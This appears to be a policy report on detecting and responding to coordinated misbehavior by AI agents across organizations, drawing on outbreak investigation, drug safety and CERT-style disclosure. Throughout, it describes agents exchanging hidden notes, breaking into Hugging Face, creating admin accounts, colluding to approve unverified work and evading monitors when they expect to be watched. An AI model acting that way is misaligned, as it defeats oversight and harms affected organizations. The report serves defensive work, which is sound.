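| Share expected to pass by chance | Expected number | Average number with 15 affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 62.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 10 | 21.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

Trying many cut-offs makes a high score more likely by chance, so the score has to be higher than in a single test to count as evidence. In Donoho and Jin's simulations of 1,000 tests, the highest score exceeded 5.03 by chance only once in 1,000 runs when they left out the strictest cut-offs. A score of 5.8 would therefore be strong evidence that something was wrong somewhere.

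Averaging works better when an action affects every organization slightly. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations at all 1,000 organizations gives a Stouffer score of 3.2, but higher criticism averages no more than about 2.5 at any cut-off, which is unremarkable. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) identifies no single best test for finding an unknown group of colluders. The highest individual score works best for a few strong signals, and the average works best for many weak ones. A pooling body should run both kinds of test and allow for the extra false alarms.

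Donoho and Jin warn that higher criticism performs poorly on strongly correlated data. It would also give 15 customers of one faulty supplier as high a score as 15 targets of one group of agents, so a high score is only a reason to start comparing explanations.

### Testing the rival explanations

Five other explanations can produce similar reports from many organizations, and each makes a prediction that investigators can check.

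| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Trouble starts when each organization receives the new version | Compare start dates during a staggered release; run the same task on both versions |
| Shared prompt or tool | Only agents with that instruction or tool misbehave | Remove it from a test copy, or add it to an unaffected agent |
| Fault at a supplier | The affected organizations share a supplier, and ordinary software may fail too | Compare customers with similar organizations that use another supplier |
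| Human attacker directing the agents | The aim appears in the agents' instructions | Ask the operator to check prompts, account ownership and payments |
| Publicity | Reports rise after a news story, but the events they describe do not | Sort reports by the date of the event; search the logs of organizations that reported nothing |

If a human attacker is responsible, the agents are still acting together and the links between reports are real. Only the agents' instructions can show who chose the aim.

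When the suspected shared cause is an update, prompt or tool, the most informative test is to run fresh copies of the agent on the same task with no means of contact. If 30 of 100 isolated copies save stray notes, contact isn't needed to explain similar notes at many organizations. But if none of 1,000 isolated copies produces a particular string, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and the same string at six organizations needs another explanation.

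Investigators can also change the copies' roles or sampling settings. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation between copies from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving them different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. Copies that match only because they share the same tendencies should match less often after such changes, while agents that have exchanged an answer should mostly still agree.

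Changing the order of the options can also help distinguish coordination from a shared cause. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to choose the answer another player would choose, without communicating. The models often matched each other as well as people do, and models from the same family matched more often. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list. If investigators shuffle the list separately for each copy, the choices of copies that choose by position will scatter, but copies following a message will still choose the option it names.

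### Signs that agents acted together

Ruling out these explanations one by one does not prove coordination, because the real cause may be something nobody listed. Investigators also need positive evidence, of which there are four main kinds:

- Messages: one agent writes text that another agent reads and acts on.
- Borrowed discoveries: an agent uses a password, file or method that it had no way to find itself but that another agent had already found.
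- Divided roles: agents do different things that are useful only in combination, as when one searches and another tests what it found.
- Dependent timing: an agent acts soon after another agent's action, whatever the date of the latest release.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had all four. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent sent about 10% of all work assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. Some agents also ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A shared fault might make many agents cheat, but it would be unlikely to make them give up their own scores to help one another.

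The absence of messages is weak evidence against coordination. In one of the settings that Rose and colleagues studied, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. They define *collusion* as requiring communication, a harmful action, and a causal link between the two, meaning that the agent would not have acted without the message. Outside a laboratory, nobody can replay events with the message removed, so in practice Rose and colleagues rely on communication, a harmful action, and an observed association between them.

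Developers can also look for evidence in the numbers a model computes internally while it produces text. Rose and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these numbers and tested them on a card game in which one agent used a code to hide information about the cards in ordinary table talk. On each of four models, the best method separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly, while language models reading the transcripts could not do so without examples of the code. But the classifiers were trained on agents told to collude, and their success carried over only partly to agents that colluded unprompted. Investigators who cannot see inside a model can use the method in *Colosseum* (2026), which audits teams of agents by scoring both their messages and their actions.

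A shared cause can also lead to coordination. Many of the agents that sought out the July board had been given impossible tasks by mistake. That fault gave each of them a reason to cheat, and they then found one another. Investigators who find a faulty task or update should therefore keep looking for contact between agents.

### Investigating a cluster like an outbreak

Disease investigators follow a set order of steps so that they do not skip any under pressure. CDC's *Investigating an Outbreak* says the work must be "quick and clean". Its first eight steps can apply to AI agents with few changes.

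In a hypothetical case, 26 companies report in the first two weeks of March that their purchasing agents have created folders nobody asked for. All the agents use one developer's model.

1. Prepare. The pooling body finds a contact at the developer and asks the companies to keep their logs, much as field teams preserve specimens in *Ten Steps of a Field Investigation*.
2. Establish that there is an outbreak. The usual count for two weeks is 4, and no company has recently changed how it monitors its agents.
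3. Verify the diagnosis. In medicine this includes ruling out laboratory error, as NextGenU's *Verify the Diagnosis* explains. Here, analysts read the original records and find that employees created three of the folders, which leaves 23 cases.
4. Define a case. The body settles on "an agent created a folder between March 1 and March 14 that its task did not require, and wrote text in it".
5. Find cases systematically. The body asks all 200 companies that use these agents to search their records, including those that reported nothing. Of the 180 that do, 42 have a case.
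6. Describe the cases. The developer released an update in stages during those weeks. Forty of the 120 companies with the new version had a case, compared with 2 of the 60 with the old one, and most cases began within two days of the company's own update. At six companies the agents also used the same discount code, which a supplier had reserved for its own staff. All six buy through one online marketplace.
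7. Develop hypotheses. The update could explain the folders. The code might have come from the update, from another agent, or from a person who planted it.
8. Evaluate the hypotheses. In isolated tests, 31 of 100 copies of the new version create a folder, compared with 2 of 100 copies of the old one. None of 1,000 isolated copies produces the code. The marketplace's log shows that one company's agent posted the code in a public comment on March 6. Agents at the other five companies read the comment between 3 and 40 minutes before they first used the code.

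The update explains the folders but not the code. The marketplace's records also allow a comparison between agents that read the comment and agents that did not. Apart from the company whose agent posted the comment, 29 companies used the marketplace. Agents at eight of them read the comment, and agents at five of those eight used the code. No agents at the other 21 companies used it. If reading the comment made no difference, the chance that all five companies that used the code would be among the eight whose agents read the comment would be about 1 in 2,100.

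### Stopping and restarting the exposure

Drug safety assessors ask whether a drug caused a particular patient's reaction, which is a narrower question than outbreak investigators ask. The main grades in the WHO-UMC system are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". Assessors consider the timing, other possible causes, what happens when the patient stops taking the drug (*dechallenge*) and what happens when the patient takes it again (*rechallenge*). A "probable" grade requires a reasonable response to stopping the drug but doesn't require rechallenge.

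A common questionnaire scores answers to similar questions. It adds two points if the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again and subtracts one if it did not. It adds two if no other cause could explain the reaction and subtracts one if another could. A total of 5 to 8 means "probable", and 9 or more means "definite". WHO-UMC cautions that no such system has produced a reliable numerical probability, and that deliberately repeating the exposure is rarely ethical. For a series of cases, UMC's *Clinical assessment* uses the Bradford Hill criteria, which include the strength of the association and whether the cause came before the effect.

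For AI agents, the "exposure" is whatever investigators suspect, such as a channel for messages or a new version. They can change one while leaving the other alone:

| Change | If the agents depend on contact | If the update is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Close the channel, keep the new version | Misbehavior should fall | Little change |
| Restore the old version, keep the channel open | Misbehavior may continue | Misbehavior should fall |
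| Reopen the channel for isolated test agents | Misbehavior should return | Little change |

Rechallenge is easier to justify with agents than with patients, because investigators can do it on test copies that have no access to real systems. Dechallenge is harder to interpret, because agents with memories may continue what they started after the suspected cause is removed.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, measured this persistence in a game devised by Shi and colleagues, who had found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Two agents check each other's work on computer code. Neither may approve the other's work without its complete log, but the logs are far too long to send through the channel between them. Approval is rewarded, so many pairs start approving anyway. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs just after they began doing so and resumed each under different conditions,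 for 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the share of rounds in which both agents broke the rule.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, and a fresh agent replaces one of the pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |
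| Reward continues, and a fresh agent replaces one of the pair | 33% | 79% | 49% |

Pairs that never received the reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, but removing the reward often didn't end it. Investigators would also have to clear the agents' memories completely, because deleting only one part, such as old messages or private notes, left some collusion in eight of nine combinations of model and memory.

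After one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, the remaining agent still approved unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its decisions for the three models, while the new agent never did. An investigator who saw only the remaining agent might mistake a habit learned with a partner for a fault in the model.

With the reward still in place, the remaining agent could also restart the collusion. For GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with one experienced agent, but in only 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. Removing the underlying problem worked best. When Cahyono let complete logs through the channel, the colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. These results come from one game and from pairs that began colluding fairly early, so they may overstate how persistent collusion usually is.

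In the discount case, the marketplace hides its comments from agents for three days. Agents at four of the six companies stop using the code. Agents at the other two keep using it because they saved it in folders that the update made them create, and they stop once the companies delete those folders. Investigators then give 40 fresh agents a copy of the marketplace in which only half of them can see the comment. Thirteen of those 20 use the code, and none of the others do.

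A reasonable verdict is that the update almost certainly caused the extra folders (about 95%) and that the comment very probably led agents at the five other companies to use the code (about 90%). The first agent probably posted the code without human direction (perhaps 75%), but an employee could have told it to. These percentages are judgments, and other analysts might reasonably differ by ten points or more. The case is "probable" under the grades proposed earlier. It would become "confirmed" if the first company's prompts showed that nobody had asked for the post.

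### Agents that react, and reports that may be false

AI agents, unlike bacteria or drugs, may change their behavior because someone is counting cases, and may submit reports about themselves. Rose and colleagues describe a later study in which colluding agents were told that someone was monitoring them. Classifiers trained on the agents' internal activity still mostly ranked colluding agents as more suspicious than honest ones, but could catch far fewer of them at a fixed threshold. A threshold that works on unsuspecting agents may therefore be too high for agents that expect to be watched.

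Such reactions can also spoil a dechallenge. If agents stop misbehaving after a channel closes, they may have needed the channel, or they may have noticed the investigation. Choosing at random which organizations close the channel first, and monitoring the rest just as closely, would help separate these explanations.

People or agents could also send false reports, either to blame an innocent company or to bury real reports among hundreds of others. Rose and colleagues treat the general problem as finding the test with the best worst-case performance, which they note is hard. A pooling body can still limit the damage by counting independent sources instead of reports, so that two hundred reports from one unverified sender would count as one source.

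The readers of the reports should be independent too. If a body uses several language models to sort reports, they may all miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, which also affects models that judge other models' work. If three models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, they are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent readers. Adding a person or a simple text search would help more than adding a fourth model. Bollinger and colleagues would also keep the monitoring body itself separate from the leading AI developers.

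As the other safeguard, the body could pick organizations at random and examine their full logs, whether or not they had reported anything. Agents could not predict the selection, and a flood of false reports would not affect it. If each organization has a 5% chance of selection, the body has a 64% chance of checking at least one organization touched by an action that spans 20, and a 90% chance if the action spans 45. The checks would be useful only if the examiners could recognize the action's traces. The checks would also show how closely organizations' scores move together in ordinary weeks, the correlation the body needs for Stouffer's method.

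## Turning a signal into a warning and a response

Once a pooling body has linked several reports, it has to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and what to ask for. The agents may finish what they are doing while it waits for proof, but if it warns everyone at once, it may accuse an innocent company or show the agents which of their accounts investigators have found. Computer security teams have faced this choice since 1988.

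### The CERT Coordination Center

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet. It infected the same machines repeatedly until they became unusable. The usual estimate, little more than a guess, is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT soon analyzed the worm and wrote repairs. They relied heavily on email to distribute them, but many sites had disconnected from the network to keep the worm out. Early on November 3, a friend of Morris posted an anonymous note explaining how to stop the worm, but it took more than a day to get through.

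A warning needs a channel that will still work during the emergency. A consultant quoted by Security Magazine praises recent guidance that tells organizations to assume their main channels may fail, and to test radios, text messages and other backups in advance. Email is also risky if an organization's AI agents can read it, because they may see a warning about themselves before the security team does. The pooling body should therefore telephone.

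Within weeks of the worm, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, so that people would have one place to call. Much of the center's work today is coordinated disclosure, which gives software makers time to repair a flaw before the public learns about it:

1. Someone reports a flaw, often because the maker has not answered or because several makers have the same problem. The reporter can ask the center to withhold their name from the makers.
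2. The center checks the report and decides whether the case needs its help.
3. It looks for everyone affected. This can be the hardest step, because one faulty component may be inside hundreds of products, and some of the companies selling them may not know they use it.
4. It sets a publication date, normally 45 days after the first report, whether or not the makers have finished their repairs. Attacks already under way can bring the date forward.
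5. It publishes a note describing the flaw, the available repairs and which makers' products are affected.

The fixed date prevents one slow company from keeping everyone else uninformed. But 45 days, which suits a flaw that nobody is using yet, is too long when agents are already active. If the period had started with OpenAI's first known sighting of its agents' notes, around May 26, it would have ended on July 10, one day before agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

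Secrecy also becomes harder to keep once people know there is something to find. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a serious flaw in the system that translates domain names into network addresses. A small group of experts met in March and kept the details secret while vendors prepared patches, which they released together on July 8. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for a month. One guessed the flaw anyway, a security firm accidentally confirmed the guess 13 days after the release, and working attack code followed within days.

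### What the Conficker Working Group could and could not do

Conficker was a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Each day the infected machines tried to contact a list of internet domains for new instructions, so anyone who registered the domains first could keep the worm's author from using them. The security firm FireEye, working with Microsoft, Verisign and others, had done this against an earlier network of infected machines. FireEye could not afford to continue beyond about two weeks, and the criminals behind that network regained control.

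This time, two dozen companies joined with universities and other institutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that Conficker's creator responded by releasing version C, which greatly lengthened the list.

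| | Conficker A and B | Conficker C |
|---|---|---|
| Domains generated each day | 250 | 50,000 |
| Top-level domains, such as .com or .cn | 5, then 8 | More than 100 |
| Domains each machine tried per day | 250 | 500 |
| Machines that one unblocked domain could reach in a day | All that were online | About 1% |

The group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with registries in over 100 countries, and it blocked most of the domains. It depended on ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, and on the national registries. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* describes trust as critical to that cooperation.

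Nearly all of the 15 working group members interviewed by The Rendon Group thought they had kept the worm's author from gaining control of the infected machines. That is somewhat generous, since they were judging their own work and nearly a million machines had received version C despite the blocking. Version C also let machines update one another directly, and in April 2009 the author used it to install a program that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software. Nobody knows whether the author ever planned anything worse.

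The group considered its biggest failure to be not getting the infected machines cleaned up. A year after the worm appeared, versions A and B remained on between 5 and 13 million computers, even though Microsoft had released a patch before the first infection. Cleaning needed millions of owners to act, rather than the cooperation of about a hundred registries that blocking needed.

AI agents also depend on a few gatekeepers, since most capable agents must contact a model on a developer's or cloud company's servers. A pooling body should therefore build its closest working relationships with those companies, because getting every small victim to change a password will be much slower. The members also recommended hiring two or three staff to direct the volunteers, keeping the data with a neutral party, and creating an official way to alert the government, because personal contacts were not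 reliable enough.

### A ladder of warnings

A warning about AI agents can start with a phone call. The proposed ladder below uses the grades of suspicion described earlier. Its time limits are judgment calls, which a real body would adjust with experience.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time allowed | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query to a few likely holders of evidence | One suspected case, and a reason to think the recipient has relevant records | Any analyst on duty | Recipient saves its logs at once and answers within 24 hours | A few hours of staff time; the recipient may learn who the victim is |
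| Confidential look-back request to all members | A suspected case with an identifier that members can search for | A senior analyst | Answer within 3 days, including "nothing found" | About an hour per member; a leak would expose the identifier |
| Restricted alert | A probable case, and something recipients can do about it | Head of the pooling body, after telling the original reporters | Body sends it within 4 hours of the match | Members block innocent accounts; the agents may change their methods |
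| Request to pause a workload | A probable case, signs that the activity is continuing, and a likely source | The body asks; the operator's duty staff decide | Answer within 1 hour; pause lasts up to 24 hours unless renewed | Lost work, or harm to people who depend on the service |
| Public warning | A confirmed case, or a probable one that threatens people the body cannot reach privately | Head of the body, with an outside adviser | Within 24 hours if harm is continuing | A false accusation, a flood of stimulated reports, or imitation |

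The body can skip steps. In the invoice case, the package host reports three source addresses, and an analyst asks the cloud company that owns them to save its records. When the freight company reports the same string, "invsync-k7", both cases become probable. The body phones the freight company and asks it to close the account, asks the vendor that rents out the invoice agent to pause it, and asks all members to search for the string. The body would need to issue a public warning only if the search showed that the agents were also using sites whose owners it could not contact, such as small wikis.

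The organizations that sent the reports should get the warning first. They may still be in danger, since the freight company's account stays open until somebody explains what it is for. They can also correct a mistaken match. If they get no reply, they have little reason to report again, so feedback matters as much as legal protection for keeping reports coming.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which goes in several directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority. A pooling body has to do both. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) describes a government agency that tries to do both. The agency uses reports to help the organizations that sent them, to track trends and to write new advice, but it cannot use volunteered information for regulatory purposes.

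### The test for notifying an outbreak

The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations gave governments a written test for deciding when to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). Countries must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. For other events, officials answer four questions. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The table adapts the questions to AI agents and applies them to two earlier examples.

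| Question in the regulations | Equivalent for AI agents | OpenAI's sighting, around May 26 | Freight company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Could the conduct cause serious harm? | Unclear | Unclear |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is the conduct unusual for these agents? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could it reach other organizations? | Yes, because an agent had found internet access | Unknown |
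| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Would others probably block these agents if they knew? | Possibly | No |

Under the test, OpenAI would have had to notify the pooling body in May, even without knowing why the agents were leaving notes, but the freight company would not. The regulations also let a country consult the WHO confidentially about an event that does not meet the test, and a similar option would suit an administrator with one strange account. When the WHO hears a rumor from another source, it can ask the country to verify it, and the country must give a first answer within 24 hours. The query on the lowest step of the ladder is based on that rule.

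The test works better for clear cases than for doubtful ones. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked national officials to apply it to ten invented events (*Should This Event Be Notified to the World Health Organization?*, 2011). A median of 82% of officials agreed with an expert panel on the events the panel thought a country should report, compared with about half on the others. Most of the disagreement therefore came from over-reporting, which is the better error for a body that wants weak signals.

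Notifying the WHO does not alert the public. The WHO's director-general decides separately, with advice from a committee, whether to declare an international emergency. This separation lets a country report early without immediately causing alarm, but the declaration can come late. The WHO announced the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August 8, after more than 900 deaths. The ladder therefore needs a time limit at every step, not only the first.

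### Why one identifier finds more than a general alert

OpenAI searched twice for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. The search for signs of the intrusion found about 285 transcripts, and the search for the name of the message board's storage area found 1,196. About 700 agents had joined the attack, so the first search missed more than half of them.

Recipients of a general alert have to judge what looks suspicious, but if the alert includes an identifier, they only have to search for it. Suppose a body has 200 members, six of which hold traces of the same agents. If it asks everyone to look for "unusual agent activity", perhaps 30% will do so. If each of those has a 20% chance of recognizing a real trace and a 10% chance of reporting something harmless, the body can expect 0.4 real finds and about six false ones. If it names "invsync-k7" instead, perhaps 80% will run the search, and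 almost any of the six that does so and still has its logs will find the string. The body can then expect nearly five real finds and hardly any false ones.

A request limited to the identifier would miss agents that used another name, as well as similar misbehavior by unrelated agents. Anthropic found three such incidents when it looked back in July, after OpenAI's announcement had described a kind of behavior. A body should therefore first request a search for the identifier, then a less urgent search for similar behavior.

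In November, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, changed its incident form to collect more of the details needed to match related attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The form now asks for more detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Many unrelated attackers use the same techniques, so a shared technique is much weaker evidence of a link than a shared hostname. A separate rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours. CISA was expected to finalize it in September (SC Media, 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*), but it was still waiting for White House review on November 10.

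### What a warning can give away

A look-back request should contain the string, the dates to search and the kind of log that might hold it. It does not need a working password or an explanation of how the agents broke in. A restricted alert may need to explain the method, because members cannot fix a weakness they don't understand, but the body can send that explanation only to those who have to fix the weakness.

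Even a careful request may reach the agents or their operator. Conficker's author watched the security community closely. Version B avoided domains that researchers were known to use and included an encryption method published barely two months earlier. Agents could react much faster. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within two days of the company bringing its rebuilt server online, without any public warning.

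Investigators sometimes respond to this risk by watching quietly to learn how far a group extends. This is reasonable only if the agents are not harming anyone and the operator can stop them immediately. Otherwise, the operator should copy the logs and then close every known channel at the same time. Closing one channel first would warn the agents while they could still use the others.

### Stopping the work

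Pausing an agent's work costs money, and longer pauses cost more. If a pause costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* when the suspicion is correct, it is worthwhile if the probability of misbehavior exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. Suppose an idle evaluation costs $10,000 an hour and the agents could do $2 million of damage. A four-hour pause is then worthwhile at a probability above 2%, but a four-day pause only above 48%. A body can therefore request a short pause on moderate evidence and use the time to gather more.

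At a 2% probability, though, 49 of every 50 pauses would be unnecessary, and the operator would bear the losses while others received most of the benefit. The calculation also changes when people depend on the agents. A hospital, for example, could cut an agent's internet access but let it keep scheduling appointments. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that organizations that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than necessary. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for Amazon Web Services' customers, advises each team to write a decision tree before an incident, listing what it can isolate without breaking a live service and the consequences of doing nothing.

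OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. On July 19, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours after the first useful alert to begin stopping the runs. A faster system would have saved little of that time if responders spent most of it understanding the alert and deciding what to do. OpenAI has also shown that it can sustain a long pause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

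The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October advise developers to build ways to block, contain or terminate agents after an incident or a near miss, and to write down in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios, with automatic enforcement. They also advise running regular drills, and checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This is good advice for restarting. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7 although the people in charge did not know about the message board. An executive who had to approve the restart could have asked every team for its records first. But waiting for an executive to approve a pause could delay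 containment when hours matter. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that in December CISA urged organizations to authorize containment in advance. Duty staff should be able to stop a workload without asking anyone, but restarting it should require senior approval.

Nobody has yet settled who would send a pause request. Hoefer explains that the October practices create channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies, but the practices do not make any agency responsible for matching reports and asking other companies to act. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 people, still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities as future work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders in government,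 industry and research, who ranked incident sharing second in importance among AI security measures and response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, but the paper does not list playbooks among the recommendations that could benefit that company.

### Independent investigation

After the agents have stopped, someone has to find out why the warnings failed, but the company involved has reasons to keep the inquiry narrow. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents but excluded its own detection and response from the review. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also proposes specifying which data developers must preserve, making it easier to identify whose agents are responsible, and checking that developers carry out their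 plans to fix failures.

The US government's main attempt at something similar in cybersecurity shows how much depends on legal powers. A 2021 presidential order created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could not compel anyone to provide evidence. The order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds operation, but the board never published a review of it. It still produced useful work, including a 2024 report that found Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at telephone companies.

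The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is a stronger model. It can demand records, and it does not regulate airlines, so it has no rules to defend. Companies lend technical staff to its investigations but may not send lawyers, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in suits for damages. An equivalent for AI would need experts who can read agents' logs, and most of these experts now work for developers or for a few organizations close to developers. Johnson reports that critics object to the reliance on small nonprofits such as METR and ask why developers do not use established incident response firms. A mixed team would partly address that objection, as long as the developer did not choose its members or decide what they could examine.

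## Choosing a design and testing it before it is needed

A pooling body can ask for a pause within hours only if it can already search the evidence, so its designers must decide where to keep that evidence. With a central database, members send in full reports and logs. In a federation, members keep their logs and answer questions about them. A hub holds only linking identifiers and short summaries, and members keep everything else.

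### Central database, federation or hub

Health researchers have long used the first two arrangements. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases* (Dolk, Damase‐Michel and colleagues, 2026) describes how EUROmediCAT, a European network, uses both to study whether medicines taken in pregnancy cause birth defects. The network's central database combines records from 19 registries in 14 countries, but each year's births reach it 19 months late, partly because registries wait for diagnoses made in a child's first year. Its distributed database links birth defects to prescriptions at ten centers in eight countries. No patient's record leaves its country, but the linking nearly always requires extra permissions and payments.

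The FDA's Sentinel network is a much larger federation, with about 500 million patient identifiers from 2000 to 2024. According to *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*, a coordinating center writes each question as a program, which the members run behind their own firewalls before sending back totals. AI developers could use the same method to count the agent sessions that wrote to shared storage last week. But in a federation somebody must already know what to ask, and nobody would think of searching for "invsync-k7" until one organization had reported it as odd.

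| | Central database | Federation | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to search, but members may take weeks to send and clean their logs | As slow as the slowest member | Minutes after a second matching report |
| Privacy | One break-in exposes everyone's logs | Logs stay with their owners | One break-in exposes identifiers and summaries |
| Coverage | Companies with trade secrets may refuse | Only members with staff and software to answer queries | Anyone who can fill in a short form |
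| Resistance to tampering | Agents cannot alter copies already sent, unless they break into the database | Agents or members can alter logs before a query | Early copies of key details are safe, but anyone can send a false report |
| Cost | High for the body | High for each member | Low for both, apart from follow-up requests |

A hub is the best starting point for weak signals because it is cheap and small organizations that have been harmed can join. Its main weakness is that analysts can search only the details that someone thought to copy into it. *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences* finds that central collections are easier to search and check, but often impractical across national borders. A hub can gain some of that advantage by querying members' logs once it has a lead.

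The hub should also do as much of the technical work as it can, such as converting times to UTC. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues note in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* that a system usually adapts more easily when the center processes the data, because fewer participants have to change what they do.

### Who might run it

A government agency could offer steady funding and, if legislators agreed, the power to demand logs, but it could also frighten people out of reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine safety-critical US industries and finds that few reporting systems try both to learn from failures and to punish them, because the two aims need opposite designs. If a regulator wants reports for enforcement, it should collect them through a separate system.

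An industry body would have the technical skill and could start quickly, but its members would judge one another's agents, and it might neglect outsiders. A neutral institute, like the university center that has coordinated software warnings since 1988, would be easier for both sides to trust, as long as no single funder could close it.

Agents cross borders easily, which favors an international group. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international federation, independent of AI developers, that could start with philanthropic money and get private data through national AI safety institutes. Those institutes would need to report on themselves too, since AISI's test agents attacked outsiders in July. But an international body would take longer to set up, because countries differ on what companies may share.

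A reasonable compromise is a neutral institute in one country, funded by a government contract, developers' fees and grants. It could exchange identifiers with similar hubs abroad while governments negotiated any more formal arrangement.

### One design, replayed against the events of 2026

The design below combines a hub with follow-up queries.

1. Each large developer sets up one desk that receives anomalies from all its teams and forwards suspected cases to the hub.
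2. Anyone else can file a suspected case directly, on the eight-field form. Members aim to file within a day.
3. The hub compares each report's identifiers with all earlier ones. Developers also enter their internal hostnames in a private comparison, so that a victim's report can match them.
4. Members keep the original logs until the hub closes the case.
5. Analysts check for a shared cause, grade the case and follow the warning ladder's time limits.
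6. Members report every week how many systems they checked, even if they found nothing.

Suppose this hub had existed in May 2026 with OpenAI and Hugging Face as members. The sightings in the table come mostly from OpenAI's technical report. The filings are hypothetical, and their assumptions are in italics.

| Date | What the member would have filed | What it could have matched | Earliest plausible link |
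|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | OpenAI: notes between agents and forbidden internet access. *The team recognizes these as reportable.* | No outside report; OpenAI's own server held notes from May 12 onward | Between separate OpenAI runs, within days |
| June 27 | OpenAI: a port sweep, and agents using the package server as a message board. *Staff file it although the hacking test seems to explain it.* | The May report, through the message board | June 27, between two OpenAI teams |
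| July 5 | OpenAI: an unauthorized user, plugins and storage areas | Both earlier reports | No new link, but a stronger case for a pause |
| July 13 | Hugging Face: a break-in, with stolen credentials and addresses. *It files that day and has already found OpenAI's hostname.* | OpenAI's private list of hostnames | July 13, between the companies |
| July 16 | Hugging Face: an update with traces from its log analysis. *The hostname is among them.* | The same list | July 16, if the first report lacked the hostname |

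The June 27 match would have been the most valuable. Responders already knew about the message board that day, but they would have learned from the match that another team had seen agents exchange notes and reach the internet a month earlier. They would also have had a reason to inspect the server's list of users, which included the agents' two new administrator accounts, "karchive7dee-admin" and "minizfe78".

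This replay also shows a fault in the grades proposed earlier. A case becomes "probable" when its identifier matches another organization's report, and the hub can request a pause only for a probable case. Two reports from OpenAI would therefore have remained "suspected", however closely they matched. The rule should count reports from separate teams, even within one organization, provided they are separate observations.

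OpenAI could still have refused to pause. Under its newer rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even that rule might have failed on June 27, because responders had an explanation they believed.

A link on July 13 would have come seven days before the real one, and a link on July 16 four days before. Either would have been early enough to protect OpenAI's research cluster, but too late for Hugging Face. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the company had cut off network access.

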